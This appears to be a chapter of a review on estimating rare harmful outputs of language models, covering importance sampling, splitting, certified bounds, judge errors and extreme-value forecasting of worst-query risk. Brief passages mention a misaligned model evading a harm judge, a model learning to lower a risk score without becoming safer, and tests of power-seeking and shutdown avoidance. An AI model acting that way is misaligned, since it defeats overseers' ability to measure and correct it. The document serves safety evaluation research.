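If these estimates are right, the worst outcomes account for much of the expected harm. A 10% chance of losing $100 billion is an expected loss of $10 billion, which equals the upper limit of the next level down, "severe" ($100 million to $10 billion). But Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as expert beliefs, not calibrated frequencies, and Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism of such estimates fully applies to them. The definition of catastrophe also includes harms as different as a large financial loss and the collapse of democracy. Several of the risks, such as unemployment and competition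 between developers, don't come from individual queries, so a high estimate for them isn't a reason to check queries more carefully.

### Whether it helps that real losses are bounded

Real losses are bounded. An insurer can't lose more than the combined limits of its policies, and a catastrophe can't kill more people than there are. Even if a power law with an infinite mean fits the observed events, it must stop holding above some size, so the true mean is finite.

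Economists have had a similar dispute about climate change. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), Martin Weitzman asked how much people today should give up to guarantee one extra unit of consumption in the future. Suppose future consumption is e^g, where g is growth until then, and an extra unit is worth e^(−ηg), where η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Nobody knows how variable g is, and estimating this from limited data gives g a tail that shrinks like a power law. As g becomes very negative, the value of an extra unit grows exponentially, faster than the probability shrinks, so the expected value is infinite. Weitzman called this the dismal theorem. More data makes the tail thinner, but the expected value stays infinite unless the model limits how bad things can get. The answer then depends heavily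 on that limit, which nobody knows how to set.

William Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the result holds only if the tail is heavy enough and the value of extra consumption grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. A society with those preferences would give up almost everything to avoid even a tiny chance of extinction, and real societies don't do this.

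Nordhaus has the stronger argument about infinity, and a developer shouldn't treat an infinite expected loss as a reason to spend without limit. But Weitzman's more modest point still holds, because a finite answer can depend mostly on a guess about the worst case. Suppose a = 0.74, as in the cyber data. If no loss can exceed 1,000 times the smallest one, the mean is about 20 times the smallest loss. If the limit is a million times the smallest loss, the mean is about 137 times. At a = 1.5, the same change raises the mean only from 2.9 to 3.0 times the smallest loss. A limit on losses is therefore reassuring if a is well above 1, but much less so if a is below 1.

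### What data would settle the matter

Researchers would need a record of every AI incident above some low threshold, including the harm in deaths, injuries or money and the amount of use that produced it. If the power law holds, the record needn't be enormous. The standard error of an estimate of the exponent a from n incidents is about a/√n, so 170 incidents would be enough to estimate a value of 1.3 to within about 0.2, which is roughly the precision needed to distinguish 1.1 from 1.5. Telling a power law from a log-normal curve is much harder, and data on 13,274 terrorist attacks were not enough to do it.

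The record would also need a rule for what counts as one event. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, so one flaw could harm thousands of customers at once. That harm could be recorded as thousands of moderate losses, one per customer, or as a single event that could be the largest in the record.

Some of this information may become available. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* suggests using the serious-incident reports that the EU's AI Act requires and the crash reports that US regulators collect. Trout and colleagues want insurers to pool their claims data and governments to make companies disclose severe incidents. They also warn that past losses quickly become a poor guide to AI because its abilities change so fast. A record long enough to estimate the harm from rare events would mostly describe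 models that people no longer use.

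## Estimating failures too rare to see by ordinary sampling

Incident records come too late for a developer deciding whether to release a new model. Ordinary testing also falls short, because by the rule of three it takes about three million tests without a failure to show that a failure rate is below one in a million. Several research groups have tried to estimate such rates from a few hundred or a few thousand tests, and they have had success, mostly with small models and narrowly defined failures. But their methods rely on assumptions about where the failures are, and these assumptions get harder to check as failures get rarer.

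Rare answers and rare queries, both described earlier, need different estimation methods. The rare-answer problem is to estimate the risk of a single query, where the randomness comes from how the model samples each token. The rare-query problem is to estimate what share of queries in a distribution make the model fail.

Drawing 10,000 more answers to the same query helps measure how often the model answers it badly, but won't detect a failure that occurs only on a different, rare query.

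### How importance sampling works

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a certain query once in 10,000 attempts. A developer who draws 500 answers has a 95% chance of seeing no harmful ones, since 0.9999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95. The rest of the time, the developer will usually see exactly one, which suggests a risk of one in 500, or 20 times the true figure.

Importance sampling draws the answers from a different model, called the proposal, which gives harmful answers much more often. It then corrects for the difference. Let P(x) be the probability that the original model gives answer x, let Q(x) be the probability that the proposal gives it, and let h(x) be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The query risk is the sum of P(x) × h(x) over all possible answers. Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

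query risk = Σ P(x) × h(x) = Σ Q(x) × [P(x)/Q(x)] × h(x)

The expression on the right is an average over answers from the proposal, in which each harmful answer has weight P(x)/Q(x). The developer can therefore estimate it by drawing k answers from the proposal, adding up the weights of the harmful ones and dividing by k. The weights are easy to compute because a language model assigns a probability to every token it writes, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of these token probabilities.

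Suppose the proposal in the example gives a harmful answer 20% of the time. Then 500 samples will contain about 100 harmful answers. Their average weight is 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0005/500 = 0.0001, which is correct. If all the harmful answers had the same weight, the estimate would typically be off by about 9%. The developer would need 1.25 million answers from the original model, or 2,500 times as many, to get the same precision.

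Real savings are much smaller because the weights vary. The weight of an answer is a product of one ratio per token, so small differences compound. If the two models' probabilities differ by 1% at each token, always in the same direction, the weight of a 500-token answer differs from 1 by a factor of about 145. A few answers with very large weights can then dominate the estimate.

### Harmful answers from small models

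Angell and colleagues used importance sampling on the 313 harmful requests described earlier, sampling answers from a deliberately less safe copy of the model they were testing. The copy shouldn't be too unsafe, because one that always complies tends to write harmful answers that the original would almost never write, which makes the importance weights very uneven. They therefore used a tenth of the requests to choose the version of the copy that should give the steadiest estimates.

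With 1,000 answers sampled from the proposal for each request, most estimates came close to those from 10,000 ordinary answers. For probabilities of around one in 10,000, 500 answers were enough. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, which is useful but far below the ideal factor of 2,500.

The 10,000 ordinary answers are a weak standard for the rarest failures. Ten harmful answers out of 10,000 are consistent with a true rate of about 5 to 18 in 10,000. The comparison also leaves out requests for which the ordinary sample contained no harmful answer. A request with a risk of one in 100,000 has about a 10% chance of producing at least one harmful answer in 10,000, and if it does, ordinary sampling will put its risk at one in 10,000 or more. Some disagreements at the low end could therefore come from error in the ordinary sample. The comparison also can't confirm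 the method's smallest estimates, one of which is five in a trillion.

The ranking of models can depend on how many answers a tester draws per request. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tied when tested on one greedy answer per request, but after 10,000 answers per request, Llama's share of failed requests was ten percentage points higher than Qwen's.

The same method worked for milder failures on harmless queries. The researchers tested for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and for making things up, using 20 leading questions for each. One question was about the mating habits of the Pacific tree octopus, which doesn't exist. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer fault.

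The most important result may be how much a request's wording affects the risk of a harmful answer. The researchers had another language model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get past any safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated risk rose from about one in a million to 19% under the worst rewording. The 19% figure is the highest of 25 estimates, so luck could have inflated it. But when the researchers sampled ordinary answers to the rewordings with the highest estimates, harmful answers did appear after fewer attempts. Even a precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk when people ask for the same thing in their own words.

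This method requires access to the model's weights, which outside researchers don't have for the leading commercial models. The companies that own those models could use it, though the experiments covered only single questions to models that don't reason before answering. For longer conversations, a developer would also have to simulate users' replies.

### When the proposal misses a kind of failure

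An importance-sampling estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average over many repetitions, as long as the proposal can give every harmful answer the original could give. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds. Suppose the total risk is again one in 10,000, and half of the model's harmful answers comply at once while the other half refuse first and then help anyway. The proposal complies at once in 20% of its answers but refuses and then helps in only one in 100,000.

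In 500 samples, about 100 answers will comply at once, each with a weight of 0.00005/0.2 = 0.00025. Together they contribute 0.00005 to the estimate, half the true risk. The chance of seeing an answer of the other kind is 0.5%. If one appears, its weight is 0.00005/0.00001 = 5, and it adds 5/500 = 0.01 to the estimate, 100 times the true risk. The estimate is correct on average, but it is half the true risk 99.5% of the time and about 100 times too high the rest of the time.

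The developer would have no warning of this, because 100 harmful answers with similar weights look like a reliable sample. A twofold error is tolerable when the aim is to tell a failure rate of one in 10,000 from one in a million. But if the kind of failure missing from the sample made up 99% of the model's failures, the usual estimate would be 100 times too low.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this problem under-coverage. They also point out that some methods, including that of Angell and colleagues, build the proposal from examples of the failure, which can take a huge number of samples to collect. Their own method trains a copy of the model towards the rare event without such examples, and monitors the weights during training to keep the copy from concentrating on a few easy ways of producing it.

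They tested the method on more than 300 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion, for which they had independent estimates of the true probability. For the rarest events in the group they could check best (probabilities from one in ten million to one in a billion), the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the computation for training. After training, it needed only 128 samples per estimate. On average across events rarer than one in ten million, 95% of repeated estimates fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

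A factor of 16 is good enough to distinguish one in a billion from one in a million. But the researchers had to use simple events to get true probabilities. In the group with the 800-fold gain, each event is the appearance of a particular token in the text. Harmful advice can take many more forms than a single token can, so a proposal is more likely to miss some of them. The models were also small by current standards, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters.

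### Searching for rare queries

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies the problem that the Alignment Research Center illustrated with its engineering assistant, which is to estimate the probability that C(M(x)) = 1 when the query x is drawn at random from a specified distribution. The paper, also from the centre, tries estimating this probability from the model's internal workings. Here M(x) is the model's output, and C can be almost any test of it. To test for buggy code, for example, a researcher could give the model's code to GPT-4 and check whether GPT-4 reports a bug.

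The experiments measured a much simpler behaviour, how often the model's most probable next token was one particular target token. The models had one, two or four layers, and the inputs were random strings from eight distributions, such as hexadecimal characters, fragments of Python code or English words in random order. To estimate the true probabilities closely, the researchers ran each model on 2³² inputs, about 4.3 billion, for each distribution. They picked target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs, so few that ordinary sampling would usually miss the target.

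Two of their methods search for inputs that produce the target token, then use importance sampling to correct for the bias this search introduces. The simpler one treats each position in the input separately and favours tokens that push the model towards the target. The other changes one token at a time in a guided random walk, so it can also find tokens that matter only in combination. The simpler search did better on the smaller models and the random walk did better on the larger ones, probably because larger models respond more to such combinations.

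The alternative is to extrapolate from the model's activations without finding an input that causes the failure. The better of the two extrapolation methods splits each set of final activations into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample. It then assumes that the parts are independent, so any first part can be paired with any second part, which turns n real samples into n² artificial ones.

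For example, suppose the target token appears only when both parts are unusually high, and each is that high once in 1,000 inputs. If they are independent, both are high once in a million inputs. In 65,536 samples, each part will be high about 66 times, but the chance of seeing both high together is only about 6%. Recombining the parts gives about 66 × 66 artificial successes among 4.3 billion combinations, which is the correct rate of one in a million. If the parts tend to be high together, the true rate could be as much as 1,000 times higher, and the method would miss this.

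Both search methods beat this kind of extrapolation on average. Extrapolation beat a simple method that fits a bell curve, which was barely better than guessing the same number every time. The result favours red-teaming, because any technique for finding bad inputs can become an importance-sampling method if the researcher can compute the weights.

Wu and Hilton still think extrapolation is worth pursuing, because some failures are practically impossible to find by searching. They give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit number. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen number, so an estimate of the probability based on searching would be zero. But treating the output as random easily gives an estimate of one in 2²⁵⁶. A red team would face a similar problem with a model that misbehaves only when it gets a secret code. So far this advantage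 is theoretical, and searching worked better in the experiments.

### Splitting one rare event into several common ones

Another approach, called splitting, writes a tiny probability as a product of larger ones. If F₁, F₂, …, Fₘ are increasingly extreme events, each of which can happen only if the one before it does, then:

P(Fₘ) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ given F₁) × … × P(Fₘ given Fₘ₋₁)

An event with a probability of one in 10,000 can be the last of four steps, each with a probability of one in ten once the earlier steps have happened. A few hundred samples are enough to estimate each of these probabilities, so the whole calculation may need only a few thousand. The later steps are difficult to sample because they require cases where the earlier steps have already happened.

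Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, apply splitting to queries that make a model write far too much. Their method, RareTrap, works as follows when the target is an answer of at least 20,000 tokens:

1. Draw 1,000 random queries and record how many tokens the model writes in response to each.
2. Keep the 100 queries with the longest answers. The shortest of these answers sets the first threshold, which one query in ten reaches.
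3. Make small random changes to the 100 queries, and accept a change only if the new answer still reaches the threshold. Continue until there are 1,000 queries at this level.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until at least 100 of the 1,000 answers reach the target length.
5. Multiply 0.1 for each threshold passed by the final share of answers that reach the target.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, the thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and about 335 of the last 1,000 answers reached 20,000. The estimate is 0.1³ × 0.335, or about one in 3,000. This took 3,700 queries. Ordinary sampling with the same number of queries would have found about one such answer on average. For GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, the estimate was 1.3% after 1,900 queries. In nearly all of GPT-5.4's answers that reached the limit, hidden reasoning used the whole allowance, so the user would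 have received no text.

RareTrap needs only the ability to send queries and read answers, so outsiders can use it on commercial models. It also produces hundreds of queries that cause the problem, which a developer could use to fix that problem.

The figures are estimated failure rates on random 40-token queries, which the researchers generate using a second language model, the "surrogate". These queries are nothing like a sample of what users send, so the figures shouldn't be taken as failure rates in real use. Anthropic's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial queries to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Eshra and colleagues describe their results as "controlled reference measures, not as estimates of deployment prevalence". Changing the surrogate changes the distribution of queries, which changes the estimates by up to a factor of about 100. The table shows the estimated probability of an answer of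 at least 20,000 tokens for five of the models they tested.

| Model | Model serves as its own surrogate | Qwen3-0.6B as surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 54.5% | 0.93% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 30.5% | 1.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 1.9% | 9.0% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.39% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.33% | 0.39% |

Nemotron looks much worse than Mistral in the first column and much better in the second. Only the second column is a fair comparison, because all the models in it get queries from the same distribution. But those queries are one arbitrary set of strange inputs, and a different set might well rank the models differently.

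The researchers checked four of their estimates against ordinary sampling, and in all four cases the average of five runs agreed with it. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities these checks cover. Splitting can in principle estimate much lower probabilities by adding more steps, but nobody has confirmed that RareTrap's estimates stay accurate at those probabilities.

Splitting also needs a measure of how close the model has come to failing. Length is ideal because an answer of 8,000 tokens is closer to 20,000 than one of 800 is. Progress toward a recipe for poison gas, or toward an AI agent deleting a company's database, is harder to define. Yang and colleagues point out that the perfect measure would be the probability that the failure will eventually happen, given what the model has written so far. But before the model has written anything, that probability is the number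 the developer wants to estimate.

### Splitting answers as the model writes them

An imperfect measure of harm can still help estimate how often a model gives a rare harmful answer. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) have the model write many answers to the same query at once, pausing at regular checkpoints. At each checkpoint, they group the unfinished answers using the model's activations, which contain early signs of whether the finished answer will be harmful. They then copy answers in the small groups, drop some from the large ones, and adjust the answers' weights so that each group keeps its share of the total probability.

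Suppose there are 100 unfinished answers, each with a weight of 0.01, and two look likely to turn harmful. The method might replace those two with 50 copies that share their total weight of 0.02, or 0.0004 each, and reduce the other 98 answers to 50 that share the remaining 0.98. If ten of the 50 copies end up harmful and none of the other answers do, the estimated risk is 10 × 0.0004 = 0.4%. Without the copying, if each of the two answers had a 20% chance of turning harmful, there would be a 64% chance that neither did. The estimate is still rough, because all 50 copies come from two openings.

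Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased however the answers are grouped, though poor grouping wastes computation and makes the estimate less precise. The method also needs no proposal, since the original model writes every token. A developer who later changes the definition of harm can regrade the same answers and get another unbiased estimate. Importance sampling could fail after such a change, because a proposal built to produce one kind of harm might almost never produce another. But the method returns zero when it finds no harmful answers, and an unbiased estimate can still be zero nearly every time.

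### How to score an estimate

To compare methods, researchers need a way to score their errors, and the usual squared error is useless here. If the true probability is one in a billion, estimates of zero and one in a million both have tiny squared errors, although the latter is 1,000 times too high. Wu and Hilton instead used the Itakura–Saito loss. If p is the true probability and q the estimate, the loss is:

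p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

This loss depends only on the ratio of the two numbers and is zero when they are equal. It is larger for underestimates than for overestimates by the same factor. The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high.

The loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, and search methods often return zero for the rarest events. Wu and Hilton avoided this by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would know the true probabilities in practice. The adjustment probably helped the search methods in particular, since they returned so many zeros.

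Parulekar and Liu propose a family of losses that stay finite at zero, with a parameter, α, that sets the balance between penalties for overestimates and underestimates. At α = 1.5, errors by the same factor in either direction count about equally. At α = 2, the loss is close to Itakura–Saito, and underestimates count more.

They also introduce a splitting method that works on activations instead of text. It starts from a curve fitted to the model's normal activations and moves in steps towards activations that would produce the target token. On Wu and Hilton's test, when the loss weighted overestimates and underestimates equally, splitting beat the recombination method described above on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. When the loss penalized underestimates more, recombination won because it tends to overestimate.

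For developers, too, which error is worse depends on how they will use the estimate. If it will decide whether to release a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, an estimate 100 times too low is much worse than one 100 times too high. The two errors are about equally bad when the estimate will decide which of 50 minor faults to fix first. But a method that scores better by overestimating hasn't measured the risk more accurately, and its errors were largest for the rarest events, where developers most need help.

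The "true" probabilities in this test are also uncertain. For a token with a probability of one in a billion, 4.3 billion inputs contain only about four successes, which gives a typical error of 48%. The methods' errors were usually much larger than this, so this uncertainty doesn't explain the differences between them. But because successes are so few, testing a method on events rarer than one in a billion would take much more computation, even with a four-layer model.

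Another drawback of using activations is that the splitting method may find some that no actual text would produce. Parulekar and Liu therefore regard their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not a safety certificate.

### Bounds that are certain

A developer might prefer a guaranteed range to a best guess. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) calculate a lower bound on query risk that is certain to be correct, given a classifier that labels which answers are harmful.

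The possible answers to a query form a tree that branches at each token. The probability of reaching a point in the tree is the product of the token probabilities along the way. The researchers search the branches that look most likely to lead to harm, and whenever they reach a point that the classifier labels harmful, they add its probability to a running total. Any harmful answers they haven't found would add to the true risk, so the total is a lower bound on it. A bad search makes this bound less informative but still valid, and more searching can only raise it.

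The researchers tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-4. In one experiment with Llama-3.2-3B, a search limited to 1,000 tokens showed that the risk was at least four in ten million. Ordinary sampling with the same limit found no harmful answers, so its lower bound was zero. For a different query to Phi-4, the lower bound was about two in 100 trillion, which is certain but almost useless to a developer.

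The method itself gives no upper bound. The upper bounds in these experiments come from ordinary sampling and, at 95% confidence, were about 5% for the query to Llama-3.2-3B and 28% for the query to Phi-4. More samples would lower them, but only at the rate given by the rule of three. A lower bound can prove that a model is more dangerous than its developer claims, but the developer needs an upper bound to show that the model is safe enough to release.

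The guarantee also covers only what the classifier detects. In the main experiments, the classifier checked for any of three listed terms, so the bounds are on the probability that at least one of them appears. An answer could contain one of the terms and be harmless, or avoid all three and be dangerous. The calculation assumes that once an answer is harmful, nothing the model writes afterwards can make it harmless.

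### Errors by the judge

Every method in this section that estimates harm needs a judge to decide which answers are harmful, and the judge's mistakes matter more as the harm gets rarer. Suppose the true risk is p, the judge catches a share s of harmful answers, and it wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones. Even with unlimited samples, the measured risk will be:

p × s + (1 − p) × f

If the true risk is one in a million, and the judge catches 90% of harmful answers but wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, the measured risk will be about 101 in a million. About 100 of those 101 flagged answers will be false alarms, while the harmful answers the judge misses lower the measured risk by only 0.1 in a million.

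Importance sampling makes these false alarms easier to spot. With the proposal that gives harmful answers 20% of the time, about 400 of 500 samples are harmless, and the chance that the judge wrongly flags any of them is only 4%. If it does flag one, that answer will have a weight of about 1.25 and will raise the estimate to 0.25%, which is 2,500 times the true risk. Harmful answers have an average weight of only 0.000005, so a developer who reads the flagged answers with the largest weights will usually find the mistake. But some large weights belong to real failures that the proposal rarely produces, so discarding those answers unread would be wrong.

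Systematic misses are harder to deal with. If the judge never recognises a certain kind of harmful answer, s is zero for that kind, and no amount of sampling will reveal it. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could cause harm in ways that evade the judge. A person reading the flagged answers wouldn't notice, because the judge wouldn't have flagged the harmful ones.

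### Which queries the estimate describes

Even a perfect estimate applies only to the kind of queries it assumes. Angell and colleagues used fixed lists of requests that were likely to cause trouble, because the risk from a typical harmless query is so low that checking their estimates of it would have been impractical. Wu and Hilton used random strings. None of these figures gives the failure rate of a chatbot in public use.

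The obvious next step is to combine importance sampling with representative traffic, and Angell and colleagues suggest something similar, using a model that imitates ordinary users. OpenAI can already replay real conversations with a new model, though its method can't be expected to measure failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A developer could take 100,000 such conversations and draw 500 answers to each from a less safe copy of the model. Generating those 50 million answers would be expensive but possible for a large company. If the risk were spread thinly over most queries, the developer could then estimate a failure rate far below one in 200,000.

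Sampling could miss the risk entirely if it is concentrated in a few queries. Suppose one query in a million always gets a harmful answer and the others never do. A sample of 100,000 queries then has about a 90% chance of containing no harmful ones, in which case the developer would measure a risk of zero no matter how many answers they drew for each query. The distribution of queries can also change after release, for instance when a new jailbreak spreads. To estimate the risk of the riskiest queries outside the sample, a developer has to extrapolate from the riskiest ones in it.

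## Forecasting the worst query of a large deployment

In February 2025, Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published a way to do this extrapolation. A developer measures the query risk of a few hundred or a thousand queries, works out how quickly the highest risks rise as the sample grows, and assumes that the pattern continues. The method can work even if no query in the sample has caused a failure. It forecasts three quantities for a deployment of n queries with risks p₁, p₂, …, pₙ:

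- Worst-query risk is the largest of the n risks.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose risk is above a chosen threshold, such as 50%.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure if the model answers each query once, which, as before, is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

The three measures can be very different. If 100,000 queries each have a risk of one in 10,000, the worst-query risk is 0.01% and no query comes near a 50% threshold, but the aggregate risk is over 99.99%.

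### Extending a line into the tail

The method comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. The average of many independent values tends to follow a bell curve, almost regardless of where the values come from. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the largest value similarly approaches one of only three shapes as the sample grows. Hydrologists use this result to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

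Jones and colleagues assume that query risks follow the shape called the Gumbel distribution, once each risk p has been converted to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). In the tail of a Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises. The forecast has four steps:

1. Measure the risk of each of m test queries and convert it to a score.
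2. Take the ten highest scores. The highest stands for a frequency of about one in m, the second highest for two in m, and so on.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithms of these frequencies against the scores.
4. Find the score at which the line reaches a frequency of one in n, and convert it back to a risk with p = e^(−e^(−ψ)). This is the forecast of the worst-query risk among n queries.

Suppose that one test query in 100 has a risk of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a risk of at least one in 100,000. These risks have scores of −2.63 and −2.44, so each tenfold step in rarity adds about 0.18 to the score.

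| Rarity of the query | Score | Query risk |
|---|---|---|
| One in 100 (measured) | −2.63 | 0.0001% |
| One in 1,000 (measured) | −2.44 | 0.001% |
| One in 10,000 | −2.26 | 0.007% |
| One in 100,000 | −2.08 | 0.034% |
| One in 2.5 billion | −1.28 | 2.8% |

The one-in-100,000 query therefore has a risk of about 3.4 in 10,000. If the developer had instead assumed that the risk grows tenfold at each step, the forecast would have reached 100% at one query in 100 million and exceeded 100% after that. The double logarithm prevents this because every score converts back to a probability between 0 and 1.

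The same line gives the other two quantities. About one query in 100 million would have a risk of at least 1%, which is roughly two dozen queries a day at ChatGPT's daily volume of 2.5 billion. Among 100,000 queries, the riskiest 1% would together have about a 0.6% chance of causing at least one failure, nearly 20 times the risk of the worst query alone. Most of the danger in this example comes from many queries with small risks, so blocking only the worst one would hardly reduce it.

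Small errors in the line matter more the further it extends. With only ten points, the slope could easily be off by 30%. The forecast for one query in 100,000 would then be between 1.3 and 7.7 in 10,000, which is still useful. For one in 2.5 billion, it would be anywhere from 0.6% to 8%, even if the true tail were straight.

The reason for expecting a straight line is fairly weak. Jones and colleagues argue by analogy with training, where a model's errors fall predictably with more computation, and suggest that drawing more queries is a bit like optimising for a harmful answer. In a summary for general readers, they compare the method to measuring a lake's temperature at several shallow depths and predicting how cold it is further down. But many lakes have a layer where the temperature drops suddenly, and nobody would predict that drop from measurements taken above the layer.

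### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiments covered ten chemical and nine biological substances. For each, a version of Claude trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out dangerous information. The researchers then calculated the probability that a model would answer with one particular sentence containing that information, a calculation that takes a single pass through the model. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, which had not yet had safety training.

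They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000. For comparison, they fitted a log-normal curve to every query in the sample, which means it extrapolates mostly from ordinary ones. The table gives the average error in powers of ten and as a factor.

| Quantity | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 (about 50-fold) | 2.4 (about 240-fold) |
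| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 (about 6-fold) | 3.7 (about 4,500-fold) |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 (about 20-fold) | 2.5 (about 330-fold) |

The log-normal curve's errors are good evidence that the average query is a poor guide to the worst one. The curve used far more data than the line but did worse on all three measures. It also underestimated the worst-query risk 72% of the time, against 34% for the line.

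The line's forecasts of worst-query risk were off by 50-fold on average, but 72% were within a factor of ten, so the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Many of these misses probably involve tiny probabilities, since any exact sentence is unlikely, and a developer may not care whether a risk is one in a billion or one in a trillion. The average error fell from about 100-fold with samples of 100 queries to about 20-fold with samples of 1,000.

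A harmful answer can take many forms, so the researchers also ran a more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They drew at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained a key piece of information. The forecasts in this test were off by only about 1.5-fold on average. When no query in the sample had a risk above 50% but one in the deployment did, the forecast predicted that the deployment would cross 50% in 75% of cases. The deployments were small, with at most 10,000 queries.

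The method also worked when nobody was trying to cause harm. The researchers generated about 100,000 system prompts (the instructions a business gives a model before users arrive), such as one for a medical assistant. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. One question was whether it would rather write a government agency's policies from scratch or analyse the existing ones. The method's forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the log-normal curve. Its advantage was smaller in the cases that matter most, where no system prompt in the sample had made the bad choice more likely than not. The errors there were 14 and 18 points. Multiple-choice answers are also weak evidence of what a model would do with real power.

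The last experiment used the forecasts to plan red-teaming. A tester with a fixed budget could use a cheap model to write many attacks or a model costing 10 to 100 times as much to write fewer. Choosing by the forecasts gave the better option in 63% of 223 cases, a modest improvement on the 54% from always choosing the option that won more often. When the choice made more than a hundredfold difference, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

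### Tests by other researchers

Angell and colleagues tested a related forecast in 2026, using query risks they had estimated by importance sampling. They randomly assigned 30% of the 7,725 rewordings of harmful requests described earlier to an evaluation set and treated the other 70% as the deployment. If F(τ) is the share of evaluation queries with a risk of at most τ, the forecast chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. They report that this forecast matched the deployment queries well.

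This test was easier than it sounds. Each request had 25 rewordings, so almost every request in the deployment also had some in the evaluation set. The deployment was only a little over twice as large as the evaluation set, and the forecast used the observed risks directly, without extrapolating, so it assigned zero probability to any risk above the highest in the sample. The result shows that a sample of rewordings represents other rewordings of the same requests, but not whether a forecast can predict a query far worse than those already measured.

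The forecasts did badly on a harder test. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied the line to about 86,000 real WildChat queries that the dataset marks as toxic. It measured the probability that each of 11 open-weight models, with between 270 million and 32 billion parameters, would begin its answer with an offensive word. Every model's worst-query risk was higher than forecast at some deployment sizes. At the size where each model's forecast did worst, the median underestimate ranged from 5-fold to 246-fold. Larger models were no more predictable than smaller ones.

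These figures are a worst case, since they come from the least favourable deployment size for each model and from samples of only 44 queries. But small samples may not be the only cause of the errors. On a similar measure for one of the models, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 queries and too high with 5,000 or 25,000, so a developer would not have known the direction of the error in advance.

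Schwarzer and Niekum trace the errors to several sources, including chance, which affects every model. With ten points, the forecast tends to be too high because the top score in a sample usually lies further out in the tail than the method assumes. This probably helps explain why Jones and colleagues underestimated the risk only 34% of the time. This upward bias is not a reliable safety margin, because its size varies with the sample and the shape of the tail.

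The second source is curvature. The line will be too low if the true tail bends upwards, and too high if the scores level off near a maximum.

The most dangerous error occurs when the deployment contains a rare kind of query that is missing from the sample. The sampling methods described earlier fail in this case too. The line would fit the other queries perfectly and still miss all the failures caused by the rare kind. No other method that uses only the common queries could do better, unless their risks happen to carry information about the rare ones.

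Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model. They fine-tune it so that its highest risks fall on the line, and penalise or block changes that make the forecast more accurate by making the model riskier. In an artificial game where a small model had to keep a password secret, the fine-tuning cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold and made the worst leak far less likely. On the toxic queries, their first attempts ruined the model's replies, but a gentler version kept them normal and cut the squared error about threefold. The idea is promising, but a model trained on a particular risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer, so a developer would need other tests to check whether it is safer.

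### Queries that people choose

All of these forecasts depend on a sample that resembles the queries the model will receive, and even ordinary users' past queries don't quite meet that condition. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a given misbehaviour in ChatGPT often varied more from week to week under the same model than from one model to the next, though changes to the system prompt may explain some of the weekly variation.

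A sample can also match the deployment on average but misrepresent its worst queries. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of queries can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still, in a large enough deployment, differ by any amount in their most extreme risks. When they sampled only the mildest family of attacks in the password game and then deployed the model against the other families, the squared forecast error more than quadrupled.

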